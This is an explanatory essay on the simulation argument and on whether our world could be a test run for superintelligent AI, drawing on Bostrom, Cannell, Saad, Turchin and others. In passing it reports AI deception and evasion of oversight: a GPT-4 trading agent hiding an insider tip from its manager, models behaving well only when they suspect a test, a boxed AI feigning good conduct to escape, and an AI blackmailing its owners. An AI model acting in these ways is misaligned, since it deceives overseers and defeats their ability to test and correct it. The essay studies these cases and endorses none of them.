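# The simulation hypothesis and AI safety: whether our world is a test run for artificial intelligence

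## What the argument claims and the simulation argument it builds on

The AI-testing argument holds that our world may be a computer simulation run to find out what kind of artificial intelligence a civilisation like ours produces. In the argument, a civilisation far more advanced than ours faces a dangerous decision about AI, such as whether to switch on a powerful system of its own. Before deciding, it would simulate many worlds at our stage of history, let the people in them build AI, and watch what happens. If it ran enough of these simulations, most people on the verge of very powerful AI would be inside one, and we would have reason to think we are too.

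Philosophers, programmers and writers on AI risk have made versions of the argument since the early 2010s, often in talks and forum posts. The argument is speculative, and no experiment available today could settle it.

The powerful AI in question is usually a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The danger is that it may not be aligned, meaning that it may pursue something other than what its makers want. Alignment depends on an AI's goals, which its conduct may not reveal. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) reviews experiments in which language models behaved better when they judged that they were in a test, and he concludes that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about a model's values. A test that the AI takes for real life would give much stronger evidence, which is why a simulated world looks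 attractive as a testing ground.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the logic that the AI-testing argument uses. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001) he argued that at least one of three statements must be true. He restated them for civilisations in general in *The Simulation Argument* (2009), roughly as follows:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they have the technology to simulate their own past.
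2. Almost all civilisations that do get the technology lose interest in using it this way.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

In 2001, Bostrom called the stage at which a civilisation has this technology "posthuman". By then it has most of the capabilities that physical law and the available matter and energy permit. He used "ancestor simulation" for a simulation of the entire mental history of such a civilisation up to that point. Base reality is the unsimulated world that houses the computer. The simulators are whoever runs the simulation, whether aliens, an AI, or descendants of humans.

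According to Bostrom, the most natural reading of the extinction option is that civilisations destroy themselves with some powerful technology. His main example in 2001 was self-replicating nanobots, not AI. A civilisation could also stay near our level for a very long time and then die out, or collapse and never recover.

For the loss-of-interest option to hold, interested civilisations would have to be extraordinarily rare, because even one could run an enormous number of simulations. General agreement that it is wrong to simulate suffering people would not be enough, because advanced societies would also have to stop every wealthy individual who disagreed. Posthumans might also stop wanting to run simulations. Bostrom grants that minds so far ahead of ours might learn nothing from replaying history and might have more efficient ways to enjoy themselves.

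The AI-testing argument adds a motive for running simulations. A civilisation might run them because it feared what its own AI could do, even if it had no curiosity about its past and no taste for historical games. White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, had already proposed a similar motive based on other dangers. He argued that a civilisation like ours probably needs large, psychologically realistic simulations of society to get past the threats of self-extinction that states and individuals pose, and that Bostrom's loss-of-interest option therefore needs revising. If survival depends on simulation, civilisations that last long enough to simulate worlds will have had a reason to do so.

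The rest of Bostrom's reasoning depends on two assumptions. One is that a computer can support a mind. Philosophers call the general idea that a mind does not depend on the particular material that runs it substrate-independence. Bostrom needs only a weak form of it, that a computer reproducing the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, say neuron by neuron, would have experiences. He does not defend this assumption. If it is false, simulated people feel nothing, and anyone who feels something can conclude that she lives in base reality.

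A milder version of that worry applies even if computers can be conscious. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, consider the possibility that consciousness takes a lot of computing power to simulate and is of no practical use to the simulators. Most simulations would then contain characters that behave like people but experience nothing, so having experiences would be evidence of living in base reality.

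The other assumption is what Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If a certain fraction of all people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your probability of living in a simulation should equal that fraction. Bostrom defends the principle in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) against the suggestion that we might be an early generation, living before anyone has built a simulation. He replies that if everyone with experiences like ours made that guess, almost everyone would be wrong.

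He is more cautious about people whose experiences differ greatly. He writes that it is unclear whether indifference applies among them, and gives this as his reason for concentrating on ancestor simulations. The AI-testing argument often relies on these less certain cases, since its simulators may be aliens or machines and the worlds they simulate may have no counterpart in their own past.

### The formula and the 2011 patch

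With these assumptions in place the argument becomes arithmetic. It needs four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the stage at which they can run ancestor simulations.
- f_I is the fraction of those civilisations that are interested in running them.
- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

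The formula is:

f_sim = f_P·f_I·N / (f_P·f_I·N + 1)

To derive the formula, let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. For each real history, there are on average f_P·f_I·N simulated histories, and every history, real or simulated, has H people. H therefore appears in every term and cancels. The 1 in the denominator stands for the real history.

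Suppose one civilisation in a hundred reaches the required stage, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations. The product f_P·f_I·N is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. With N still at a million, f_sim falls below one half only if fewer than one civilisation in a million both reaches the stage and is interested.

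Bostrom expects N to be far larger than a million. He estimated in 2001 that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10^32 and 10^35 operations. At that speed, the computer could simulate all of it in about a ten-millionth of a second. With N that large, either f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to 1, which are the argument's three options.

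*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) identifies and fixes a mistake in the step where H cancels. Ancestor simulations copy only the histories of civilisations that run them, and those civilisations may have had unusually few people. Suppose only two civilisations ever exist. One has a trillion people and dies out without simulating anything. The other has a billion people and then runs 100 simulations of its past. With f_P equal to one half, the formula gives the simulated share of all people as 50/51, about 98%. But only 100 billion of the 1,101 billion people are simulated, about 9%. In such a universe, all three of Bostrom's options could be false at once.

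The correct count keeps the two populations apart. Let r be the number of non-simulating civilisations for every simulating one, and let k be how many times more people live in the average non-simulating civilisation than in the average simulating one, in both cases before the posthuman stage. If every simulating civilisation runs at least N simulations, Bostrom and Kulczycki's corrected count can be rearranged to read:

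f_sim ≥ N / (N + 1 + r·k)

In the example, r is 1, k is 1,000 and N is 100, which gives the right answer of 100/1,101. When k is 1, the populations match and the expression reduces to the original formula.

Bostrom and Kulczycki's simpler remedy is to assume that k is not astronomically large, and a limit of one million is enough for their proof. With k at a million, r at 1 and N at a trillion, f_sim is still above 99.999%. They also show how hard it would be to exceed this limit. If simulating civilisations have about 100 billion people in their early phase, roughly the number born on Earth so far, non-simulating civilisations would need to average more than 100 million billion. At a steady population of 20 billion, a species would have to last some 100 million years without developing simulation technology.

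Their other remedy is to count only people at our place in history. For example, we could rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Every history with such a processor and at least a billion people has exactly one person of rank one billion, however many others lived. Counting people of that rank is therefore the same as counting histories, so differences in population don't affect the result. The AI-testing argument is similarly restricted to people who live shortly before superintelligence. The method works only if nothing else we know about our position makes it likely that we are unsimulated.

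A later manuscript, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, disputes both repairs. It reports serious errors found in an attempt to write the arguments in predicate logic, and offers corrected versions that it describes as much less impressive. One of its objections is that "almost none" and "a significant number" are too vague to show how strong the conclusion is unless figures are given. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the head count itself.

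### The simulation argument and the simulation hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation, is only one of Bostrom's three options. Bostrom himself points out that a person can accept his argument and reject the hypothesis, for instance by holding that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they can run such simulations. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but now tends not to name a figure. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* traces an estimate of about 20% to his 2005 work and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers has put it at about 25%. Bostrom also observes that people who hear the argument often call one of the options obvious but disagree about which one.

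The simulation argument is easy to confuse with the simulation hypothesis, even in academic writing. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for signs of alien technology, credits Bostrom with the conclusion that simulated beings would vastly outnumber biological ones and that any of us is therefore far more likely to be simulated. This leaves out the argument's other two possibilities, that civilizations go extinct before they can run such simulations or lose interest in running them, and so omits most of what is open to dispute.

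An objection to Bostrom's reasoning shows why the difference matters for the AI-testing argument. His estimates of computing power rest on physics as we observe it, but if we live in a simulation, that physics may be a fiction. In a 2013 critique that White discusses, Jonathan Birch accused Bostrom of selective scepticism for trusting our science about the limits of computers while doubting that our hands are physical. Bostrom answers that the three-way claim is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, its third option is true, and if we are not, our physics is sound and his original reasoning holds.

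This is a good defence of the three-way claim, but it does not support the claim that we are in an AI test. Simulators could have other purposes, and all our evidence about what advanced civilisations need or fear comes from inside the world whose purpose is in doubt.

### The AI-testing argument, step by step

No single text is the standard statement of the AI-testing argument. Its versions share the following structure:

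1. Some civilisations become able to simulate worlds like ours, including the people in them.
2. They face a dangerous decision about AI.
3. Simulating worlds that build AI would give them information that helps with the decision.
4. They would run many such simulations, far more than there are real worlds at the same stage.
5. The people inside could not tell that they were in a simulation.
6. So people who find themselves just before superintelligence are probably simulated.

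The premise that some civilisations become able to run these simulations contradicts Bostrom's option that civilisations go extinct first. His other option, that they lose interest in running simulations, is contradicted by three premises together: AI is dangerous, simulations provide valuable information about it, and civilisations run many of them. If the people inside cannot tell that they are simulated, the indifference principle then implies that we are probably in a simulation.

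Bostrom gives several reasons for the undetectability premise. Simulators could avoid anomalies, edit the memories of anyone who noticed one, or rerun the simulation from an earlier point. Our brains usually keep us from noticing that we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of impossible events. Discussion of the simulation argument by the simulation's inhabitants wouldn't spoil it either, because people in base reality would discuss the argument too and reach the same conclusions.

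Bostrom expects the simulators to be a superintelligent civilisation whose AI has perfected the techniques of simulation. Such a civilisation has presumably already decided to build superintelligence and survived, so it would not need a simulation to inform that decision. The argument therefore works only if a civilisation can simulate whole worlds before it releases its AI, or if the simulators have a different question about AI. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn took the second approach in a 2012 talk, *Why Now?*, and Miller and Turchin (2025) later did the same in *Our Reality*. In their version, the simulator is itself a superintelligence that wants to know what other superintelligences it will meet.

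People also tend to infer too much from the sixth step, because we could probably be in a simulation without probably being in an AI test. Suppose that for every real world on the brink of superintelligence there are 100 AI tests and 900 simulations of the same size run for other purposes, such as entertainment or historical research. Someone who seems to live on the brink of superintelligence then has a probability of 1,000/1,001, about 99.9%, of living in a simulation, but only 100/1,001, about 10%, of living in an AI test. We are probably in a test only if AI tests outnumber the real worlds and all other simulations of our period combined.

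### Three separate claims

Discussions of AI tests often run together three claims that need different support.

The claim that we are in a test of AI requires every step of the argument to hold and AI tests to outnumber other simulations.

An AI could have good reason to suspect it is in a test even if nobody has ever simulated a civilisation, because developers already place their systems in staged settings. In one experiment that Habdank describes, GPT-4 worked as a trading agent in a simulated environment, acted on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Bostrom uses the term "anthropic capture" for an AI changing its behaviour because it thinks simulators may reward or punish it. This depends on the AI suspecting that it is being simulated, as does Rolf Nelson's proposal to deter hostile AIs by promising to simulate them later.

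The proposal to test our own AI in a simulated world is advice to engineers, and it doesn't depend on counting observers. Its merits depend on the cost of the test, whether the AI would believe its world was real, and whether we could learn more from other methods.

The claims affect one another. If the advice is good and many civilisations follow it, tests become more common, and any given AI is more likely to be in one. We are also more likely to be in one, if the tests contain people like us. But living in somebody else's test would not show that a test of ours could fool a superintelligence. An AI that strongly suspects a test may also behave well for that reason alone, so we learn less from its good behaviour the more reason it has to suspect one.

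Habdank proposes "Simulation Theology", which would give an AI the worldview that our universe is a simulation whose purpose is humanity, and that harming humanity would therefore end both the simulation and the AI. He presents this as an alignment hypothesis to test by experiment and does not assert that we are simulated. He adds that believing we live in a simulation does not necessarily make anyone kinder. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2001 that people who may be living in one should, other things equal, care less about others and live more for today.

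### Design tests and civilisation tests

"Testing AI in a simulation" can also describe two different experiments. In a design test, the simulators place their own AI in a false world, where the simulated people are part of the setting, to see how it behaves. They might put a finished system in charge of a simulated country's electricity supply, let it discover a way to seize control of the government, and watch whether it does. In a civilisation test, simulated people build their own AI and the simulators watch what results. They might start a planet at a stage like our 1950, leave its inhabitants to invent computers, compete and write laws, and record what kind of superintelligence they eventually release. Turchin and colleagues list both as possible motives for simulating a world, describing the first as a virtual reality that confines an AI and the second as a "singularity simulation".

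A design test yields information about one particular AI, so the people around it only have to be convincing. Simulated people without experiences might be enough. If so, design tests would add nobody to the number of conscious simulated people, and even a large number of such tests would give us no reason to think that we live in one. A civilisation test collects data on the inhabitants' decisions, so the simulators have to reproduce how people reason, quarrel and make mistakes. It is uncertain whether that requires conscious people, but the case that it does is stronger than for a design test. The civilisation test is therefore the better candidate for a world like ours, and the six steps describe this version.

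The two tests also differ in who makes the AI. In a design test, the simulators would have built the superintelligence and slipped it into our history, and our laboratories would only have seemed to produce it, whereas in a civilisation test we would have built it ourselves.

### How the idea developed

Bostrom drafted his paper in May 2001 and revised it that November, and the *Philosophical Quarterly* published it in April 2003 as *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He restated the argument in 2009 in reply to a critic, Anthony Brueckner, and published the patch with Kulczycki in 2011. In his talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, Tallinn introduced the idea of simulating the origins of other superintelligences. Bostrom described anthropic capture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and White argued in 2015 that civilisations may need simulations to survive. In 2019 Turchin and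 colleagues listed AI safety research among the possible purposes of a simulation like ours. Miller and Turchin published the most explicit case for a civilisation test in the first half of 2025. The same year, Bostrom wrote in the second version of his FAQ that the possibility of living in a simulation may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do and how people ought to create one. Habdank first posted his proposal for a simulation-based worldview for AI in February 2026.

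## Testing one's own AI in a simulated world

Engineers usually test new software on an isolated machine, where its mistakes do no damage. According to the AI-testing argument, an advanced civilisation would test its most powerful AI in the same way. Once a superintelligence controls anything important, its makers may be unable to correct it or switch it off. In a simulated world, they could watch it seize a government or poison a water supply, then change its design.

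*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) calls this "virtual boxing". Developers already do it on a small scale. One of Saad's examples is AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite of simple virtual environments for testing whether AI systems behave unsafely. These environments contain no society, so developers can't use them to test how an AI would treat one.

### Cannell's simbox

The human proposal closest to a full-scale test comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong. In a 2010 post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he suggested raising a community of AIs in a virtual world and letting them believe they are human. They would not plan an escape because they would have no reason to think there was anything to escape from, and given their evidence, they could even reasonably dismiss the idea.

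Cannell's operators see and control nearly everything. They can pause the world, rewind it, and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue. Information enters the world only while they are building it, and afterward only flows out. They never contact the inhabitants openly, though Cannell allows them to rearrange small details, send dreams, or take over a minor character.

Knowledge of AI is a problem in such a world, because people who can build artificial minds may start to wonder whether their own minds are artificial. Cannell suggested that the operators could falsify the science, making computers weaker than they are in base reality and brains seem far more powerful, so that AI seemed a distant prospect. But he also wanted the inhabitants to do useful research, for instance on faster computers and on copying human minds into them, and more falsification would make that research less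 useful. He suggested splitting the work between worlds where people study brains but have poor computers and worlds where people study computers but find brains hopelessly complex.

He also considered an openly religious world, in which a fake god called Omega works miracles and promises heaven or hell. Omega would strongly motivate the inhabitants, but this seems a bad test of character, because the operators could not tell whether the inhabitants acted out of kindness or fear of Omega.

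Cannell returned to the idea in 2022 in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. A simbox is a sealed simulation for raising and testing AIs whose design borrows from the human brain. The AIs grow up together in a world with little technology, and Cannell would keep them ignorant of computers so that they lack the concepts needed to suspect they are in a simulation. He would score each design by how altruistically its AIs treat those around them. Developers would then improve the better designs and test them again.

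The score rates the AI's design, which limits how much it tells developers about an AI they could use. For real-world work, they have to raise a new AI that knows about computers, its makers and its own nature, and nobody has tested that one. A design that reliably produces generous villagers might produce something else when the villager learns that she is a program and can copy herself.

The people in a simbox are the AIs being tested, so if we live in one, we are the AIs. But our world would make a poor simbox, because we have computers, build AI, and have been discussing the simulation argument for 25 years. Cannell's operators would have left all of that out. A civilisation test fits our world much better, because the simulators in such a test want to see AI being built.

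### How many tests there would be

Whether AI testing makes it likely that we are simulated depends on how many tests a civilisation would run. Turchin and colleagues guessed at the numbers. Under the heading "AGI safety research" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's) they list five reasons for running simulations:

- To confine the first AGI in a virtual reality: tens to thousands of runs.
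- To give an unfriendly AI a hold over its owners. The AI simulates them, either to outwit them or to make them unsure whether they are the originals, and can then blackmail them: again tens to thousands.
- To work out what humans value by simulating people, instead of writing the values down: probably just a few.
- To run singularity simulations, which replay the arrival of self-improving AI from different starting conditions: perhaps trillions, if the purpose is to deter hostile AIs.
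- To generate training data for a new AI: not very many, because even a few simulations would produce a lot of data.

These guesses can serve as N, the number of runs, in Bostrom's formula. Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes able to simulate worlds like ours, and one in ten of those uses the ability to test AI. Then one in every hundred civilisations runs tests. If each runs ten, there is one simulated world for every ten real ones, and about 9% of people at our stage are simulated. The table shows how this share changes with the number of runs, and what it becomes if both fractions are one in a hundred.

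| Runs per testing civilisation | Simulated share if 1 civilisation in 100 runs tests | Simulated share if 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 trillion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

On these figures, a prudent programme of a few dozen runs does not make it likely that we are simulated. A thousand runs might, but that depends on how common testing civilisations are, which nobody knows. The answer stops being sensitive to how common they are only if there are trillions of runs.

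Turchin and colleagues arrive at the trillions because the simulators want every potentially hostile AI to doubt whether it is in the real world, which requires simulated copies to greatly outnumber the originals. This is Rolf Nelson's proposal to deter AIs by threat, and it has little to do with testing. A civilisation that only wants to know how its AI behaves can stop running simulations when it has learned enough.

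The fraction of civilisations that run tests could also be much higher than one in a hundred. Saad gives a 60% probability that simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible within the next century if technological progress does not halt. If they do, he gives about a 75% probability that people or their successors will run at least thousands of them. Multiplying the two gives 45%. If 45% of civilisations ran just ten AI tests each, 82% of people at our stage would be simulated.

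But Saad's estimate covers simulations for any purpose, including work and entertainment, and he counts a simulation as large if it models tens of thousands of minds. Simulating a whole civilisation that invents AI is far more demanding, and AI testing is only one possible use, so his 45% is better read as an upper limit. He also expects simulations without conscious minds to outnumber those with them.

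The number of people in each test matters too. The formula assumes that a simulated world has as many inhabitants as a real one. A test might instead contain only 10,000 conscious people, enough to surround an AI with a convincing town. If one civilisation in a hundred runs a thousand such tests, there are on average 100,000 simulated people for every real world of eight billion, and the simulated share falls from 91% to about one in 80,000. Small tests add very little support to the argument, and a civilisation that is short of computing power has good reason to keep its tests small.

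### What the simulators would learn

In a design test, the simulators learn about an AI that they have already built. This is a drawback because the dangerous program is by then running on a computer in base reality, and containing it is a separate problem.

The number of runs depends on how sure the simulators want to be. If they put the AI through 300 varied situations and it never turns on anyone, they can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of situations like those. A standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. A 1% chance of catastrophe is still a terrible risk for a civilisation. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs.

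This is probably the best case for a large number of tests, since the stakes justify the resources required. One weakness is that the rule assumes release will resemble the test, which may not be true for a superintelligence. Saad describes the worry that a confined AI might recognise its position, behave well to get out, and then turn on its makers. More successful runs would give no further assurance against such an AI. The other weakness is that the people in a design test may be few or unconscious, in which case even millions of runs add little to the number of people like us.

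A civilisation test has a different problem, because the simulated people design the AI and it comes out of their history, so it may be nothing like the simulators' own. The simulators could hope to learn how often things go wrong. Saad proposes this kind of research for other dangers, such as simulating many variations of the 21st century and counting how many end in nuclear war. He also suggests using simulations to look ahead for technologies that destroy whoever invents them. To study AI this way, the simulators would start a few hundred worlds in something like our 1950 and record what fraction survive their first superintelligence and what the survivors did differently.

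The simulators would not need many runs to estimate a simple failure rate. If 30 of 100 simulated worlds end in disaster, the true rate is probably between 20% and 40%. With 3,000 disasters in 10,000 worlds, it is probably between 29% and 31%, but the extra precision is unlikely to affect a decision about releasing an AI. Model error soon becomes the bigger problem. If the simulated people are more reckless than the simulators, or their computers work differently, more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting for those differences.

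Comparing policies takes more runs than a safety check. Suppose the simulators want to know which of fifty arrangements, such as a treaty, a single laboratory or open publication, leads to better worlds, and they run a thousand worlds for each, or 50,000 in total. If one civilisation in a hundred did this, 99.8% of people at our stage would be simulated. If one in ten thousand did, 83% would be. The argument is therefore stronger if the simulators do large-scale social science than if they only want a safety check.

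The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a co-author of Turchin's, said in an interview that we may be simulated to see whether we build superintelligence at all, which would make the simulation a test of our restraint. This would need less computation than the other civilisation tests, because the simulators could stop the run at the moment of decision and never have to simulate a superintelligence. It is less clear what they would do with the answer, since learning that 80% of civilisations go ahead would not tell them whether going ahead is wise. The answer would be more useful if they were looking for trustworthy people, perhaps to offer them something.

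All of this assumes that a civilisation can simulate societies while it still has decisions to make about AI. Superintelligence might come first and make the research unnecessary. Saad thinks we should not be confident of that, for several reasons that bear on AI tests. The first human-level AIs might be emulations, or working copies of human brains, with superintelligence still decades away. Fear of superintelligence might delay its development. Safety rules might require extensive testing in simulated settings before release, so the approach of superintelligence would create demand for simulations. Even a superintelligence would have too little computing power to calculate a society's future from fundamental physics, so it might well use simulations as an approximation.

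The emulation scenario supports the argument best, because a civilisation that can copy brains already has the main technology it needs to simulate a society. It also has a serious reason to worry about the AI that could follow. But brain emulation before powerful AI is only one possible order of inventions. On Earth, powerful AI systems have arrived while nobody can emulate a human brain.

### Keeping the AI that turned out well

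If one of the simulated worlds in a civilisation test produced a good superintelligence, the simulators might take it out and use it. In Cannell's 2010 post, the operators would eventually start "promoting" the most ethical AIs into the real world. Turchin and colleagues imagine that a benevolent AI from a singularity simulation might merge with its creator, while the simulators would switch off or punish a malevolent one.

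An AI aligned with the people in a simulation may not be aligned with the simulators. Suppose a simulated civilisation solves the alignment problem and builds an AI that faithfully does what its people want. When the simulators take it out, it still wants what those people want, and it may believe the simulators are about to switch them off. An AI that cares about everyone, whoever they are, would be safer to adopt, but the simulators would find it hard to tell which kind they had, because both would have behaved in much the same way inside the simulation.

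Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, avoided this problem in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* by releasing the simulated people. In the strategy he describes, which he calls implausible, we simulate an Earth and keep waiting or restarting until evolution produces a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, we show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than real time, so they could soon overtake us. They would also be safer from ecological collapse and better able to control any AI they built, because it would not think much faster than they do.

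Handing control to a simulated civilisation makes sense only if its people can be trusted with a world. Christiano suggests that the simulators can test this, since they can run the civilisation under any conditions they like. They would release only civilisations that would themselves hand control to a decent simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. Critics pointed out that this is hard to check, because the simulators would seemingly have to simulate the civilisation running a simulation of its own. One reply was that they could fake the result, because simulating a person who believes she has seen an enormous computation takes about as much computing power as simulating any other person. Another difficulty is that predicting what a whole alien society would decide may be as hard as aligning an AI.

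Christiano did not offer the scheme as a plan. *thinking about morally valuable unaligned ai*, a commentary on the essay, reports that he concluded an aligned AI is still preferable. The thought experiment does give a motive for simulating people at almost exactly our stage of history. It also implies that if we were in such a simulation and had passed the test, we could expect to hear from the simulators before we finished building our own AI.

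Simulators searching for a good AI or a good civilisation can stop when they find one, so they don't need a huge number of runs. If one world in twenty turns out well enough, they will need twenty runs on average. If one civilisation in a hundred conducts such a search, about 17% of people at our stage would be simulated. The number of runs becomes large only if success is extremely rare or the simulators keep going after they succeed.

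### Checking a design without running it

A civilisation that can simulate a superintelligence has the superintelligence's complete program. According to one objection, the civilisation could examine the program and prove it safe instead of building a simulated world to test it.

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no single procedure can look at an arbitrary program and always determine whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and often do, especially when they have written a program with the proof in mind. But current AI systems come out of training as billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A proof would also need an exact definition of safe behaviour, covering every situation the AI might meet. To run the AI in a simulated world instead, the simulators need only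 a large enough computer and the ability to recognise a disaster when they see one.

Finding out what an AI wants by inspecting it may well be harder than running it, but how much harder depends on the civilisation doing the testing. One that simulates minds by scanning brains and copying them cell by cell may understand very little about how they work, so it could run a mind long before it could tell what that mind wants. This is difficult to believe of Bostrom's posthumans, who have perfected most technologies that physical law allows. If they cannot tell what an AI wants by inspecting it, some deep obstacle must prevent them, and the argument's supporters would have to explain what it is.

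Operators can also combine running the AI with reading its mind, as Cannell's do by listening to every inhabitant's inner monologue. If that works, they can catch an AI that plans a betrayal but never carries it out, and they need far fewer runs than if they only watched its behavior. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* treats this monitoring as relatively easy because it assumes the AIs think in something like words. That assumption is much less certain for a superintelligence.

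The objection doesn't apply to a civilisation test, because even simulators who are good at reading programs can't read the program of an AI that nobody has written yet. To learn the kinds of AI that civilisations tend to build, they have to predict the decisions of companies and governments, and Saad's point about limited computing power applies. They might do this with cruder models than a full simulation, just as economists forecast a recession without simulating every shopper.

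### Whether a careful civilisation would create suffering people

A test that resembled our history would contain wars, famines and children dying of cancer, and running it hundreds of times would multiply the suffering. If the simulators switched off each world once they had their answer, they would also kill everyone in it. A civilisation that tests its AI because it worries the AI might harm people would seem to have the same reason not to run the test.

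Bostrom discussed this objection in 2001 as it applies to ancestor simulations in general. He replied that creating a human race isn't clearly wrong, since we tend to think it's good that humanity exists. He also replied that moral agreement would achieve little without an enforced ban. Saad agrees, and adds that the ban would need almost complete compliance because the simulations would eventually become cheap. He estimates about a 5% chance that humans would universally enforce a ban if conscious simulations became feasible.

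The enforcement point is weaker for AI tests than for simulations in general. Anyone with a large computer might simulate a world for amusement or out of curiosity, but only someone about to release a dangerous AI has a safety reason to do it. There may be few such people, and a government already watching them because of the AI could watch their simulations too.

Turchin and colleagues have a different reply. If benevolent AIs and civilisations refuse to simulate suffering, only those who do not care about it will run such simulations. Our world contains terrible suffering, so if we have simulators, they are probably more or less indifferent to it. These refusals would reduce the total number of simulations, but Turchin and colleagues think enough would remain. In their example, the probability that we are simulated drops only from 99.999% to 99.9%.

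When the probability drops from 99.999% to 99.9%, the number of simulated worlds for every real one falls from about 100,000 to about 1,000, so scruples have removed 99% of them. The same cut has a much larger effect on the probability if testing is modest. In the table's case where one civilisation in a hundred runs a hundred tests, the probability is 50%, and removing 99% of those tests lowers it to about 1%. The reply therefore works only for someone who already believes that simulations vastly outnumber real worlds.

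It also requires simulators who are both cautious and callous, which is possible because a civilisation can fear for itself without caring about anyone else. Saad notes that researchers have often harmed or killed people in medical experiments without their consent. The simulators might also be AIs that never had any sympathy for creatures like us.

The simulators need not be callous. They could be decent people who are wrong about consciousness, and such simulators could be quite common. Saad gives a probability of about 40% that, if conscious simulations become feasible, people will run them on a large scale without believing that they are conscious. He lists research into catastrophic risks among the ways this could happen, because researchers who want frequency data will run many copies. In that case, a programme intended as a safety measure would itself be a moral catastrophe.

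Better-informed simulators might look for ways to run the tests without the suffering. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could switch off people's experience during intense pain. The person would behave as usual but feel nothing, and would later falsely remember having suffered. We can't rule this out for pain that we remember or see in others, but anyone in agony now has good evidence against it.

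The suggestion also creates a problem for the AI-testing argument. If the simulators can switch off someone's experience without changing what she does, they can leave it off from the beginning and get the same data. Saad recommends something similar for medical research, where simulated subjects without consciousness, or with only pleasant experiences, could replace animals and human volunteers. A kind civilisation with this technology would presumably use it for AI tests, so nobody in those tests would have experiences like ours. Anyone who does have such experiences would live in base reality, or in a simulation run by someone less kind or less capable.

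The other possibility is that the simulators compensate the people in the test. Turchin and colleagues, who credit the philosopher Preston Greene with the idea, say that people should run simulations of past minds only if those minds go on to a pleasant afterlife when the simulation ends. This would take extra computing power and leave less for other tests, although the simulators could save some by running the afterlives slowly. A careful civilisation might still be troubled by the lack of consent, because people in a civilisation test, unlike paid volunteers in a painful experiment, cannot agree to something they must not know about.

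The same questions arise for the AI in a design test, if it can suffer. When Cannell published his plan in 2010, one reader objected that he was putting an entire civilisation in a jar for economic gain. Cannell answered that he hadn't considered the moral implications, and that they were complex. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a danger to us. A simbox is a clear case of this conflict if its AIs are conscious. To find out whether they are safe, the operators confine a whole population of them, read their thoughts and deceive them into believing they are human.

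## Simulating other worlds to learn about rival superintelligences

A superintelligence that already controls its own part of the universe might expect to meet others that arose on other planets and have different goals. It would then have reason to find out in advance what such minds want and how dangerous they are, and it could do so by simulating worlds like ours to see what AI they produce. This is still a civilisation test, but its purpose is to study possible rivals, since the simulator has nothing left to test before release.

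In a short story by the pseudonymous writer Yvain (2011), a new superintelligence called 9-tsiak reasons that an older one would see it as a nuisance and almost certainly destroy it. 9-tsiak considers building weapons that could do the older one terrible damage, so that it can negotiate the terms of a surrender. To bargain well, 9-tsiak would have to know what the older superintelligence values.

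By 2010, people had suggested that aliens might simulate us for this kind of reason. The discussion of *Dreams of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, included an "alien future" category of simulation. One reader took this to mean that aliens find humanity at an early stage and try to predict what it will do.

### Tallinn's search for someone to talk to

In *Why Now?*, Tallinn gives the superintelligence a friendlier aim, which is to find others and communicate with them. He offers the idea as speculation, in a cartoon about a programmer named Fred who learns that his work might decide the fate of the universe. The reasoning has four steps:

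1. To a mind that thinks very fast, light is slow. Signals can never reach the most distant superintelligences, and travelling to meet them would waste a great deal of energy.
2. Every superintelligence comes out of a physical process that a computer could reproduce. One superintelligence could therefore build an interactive copy of another and talk to that. If two of them did this accurately to each other, the result could be indistinguishable from a conversation between the originals.
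3. A superintelligence doesn't know whom to copy, so it has to search. It simulates many physically possible superintelligences and keeps the ones that seem interesting or useful.
4. Many of these share a past, and computing power is limited, so it simulates the shared part only once. After reaching one superintelligence it goes back a step, changes something and runs forward again. Then it goes back two steps, and so on.

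Programmers call this a tree search. Suppose that every step has two possible continuations and that a superintelligence appears after ten steps. The number of simulated moments doubles at each step, from 2 at the first to 1,024 at the tenth, for a total of 2,046. Half of these moments belong to the last step, 88% to the last three, and only 3% to the first five. Tallinn concludes that such a search would produce an enormous number of moments from just before superintelligence, so we should be less surprised to find ourselves there.

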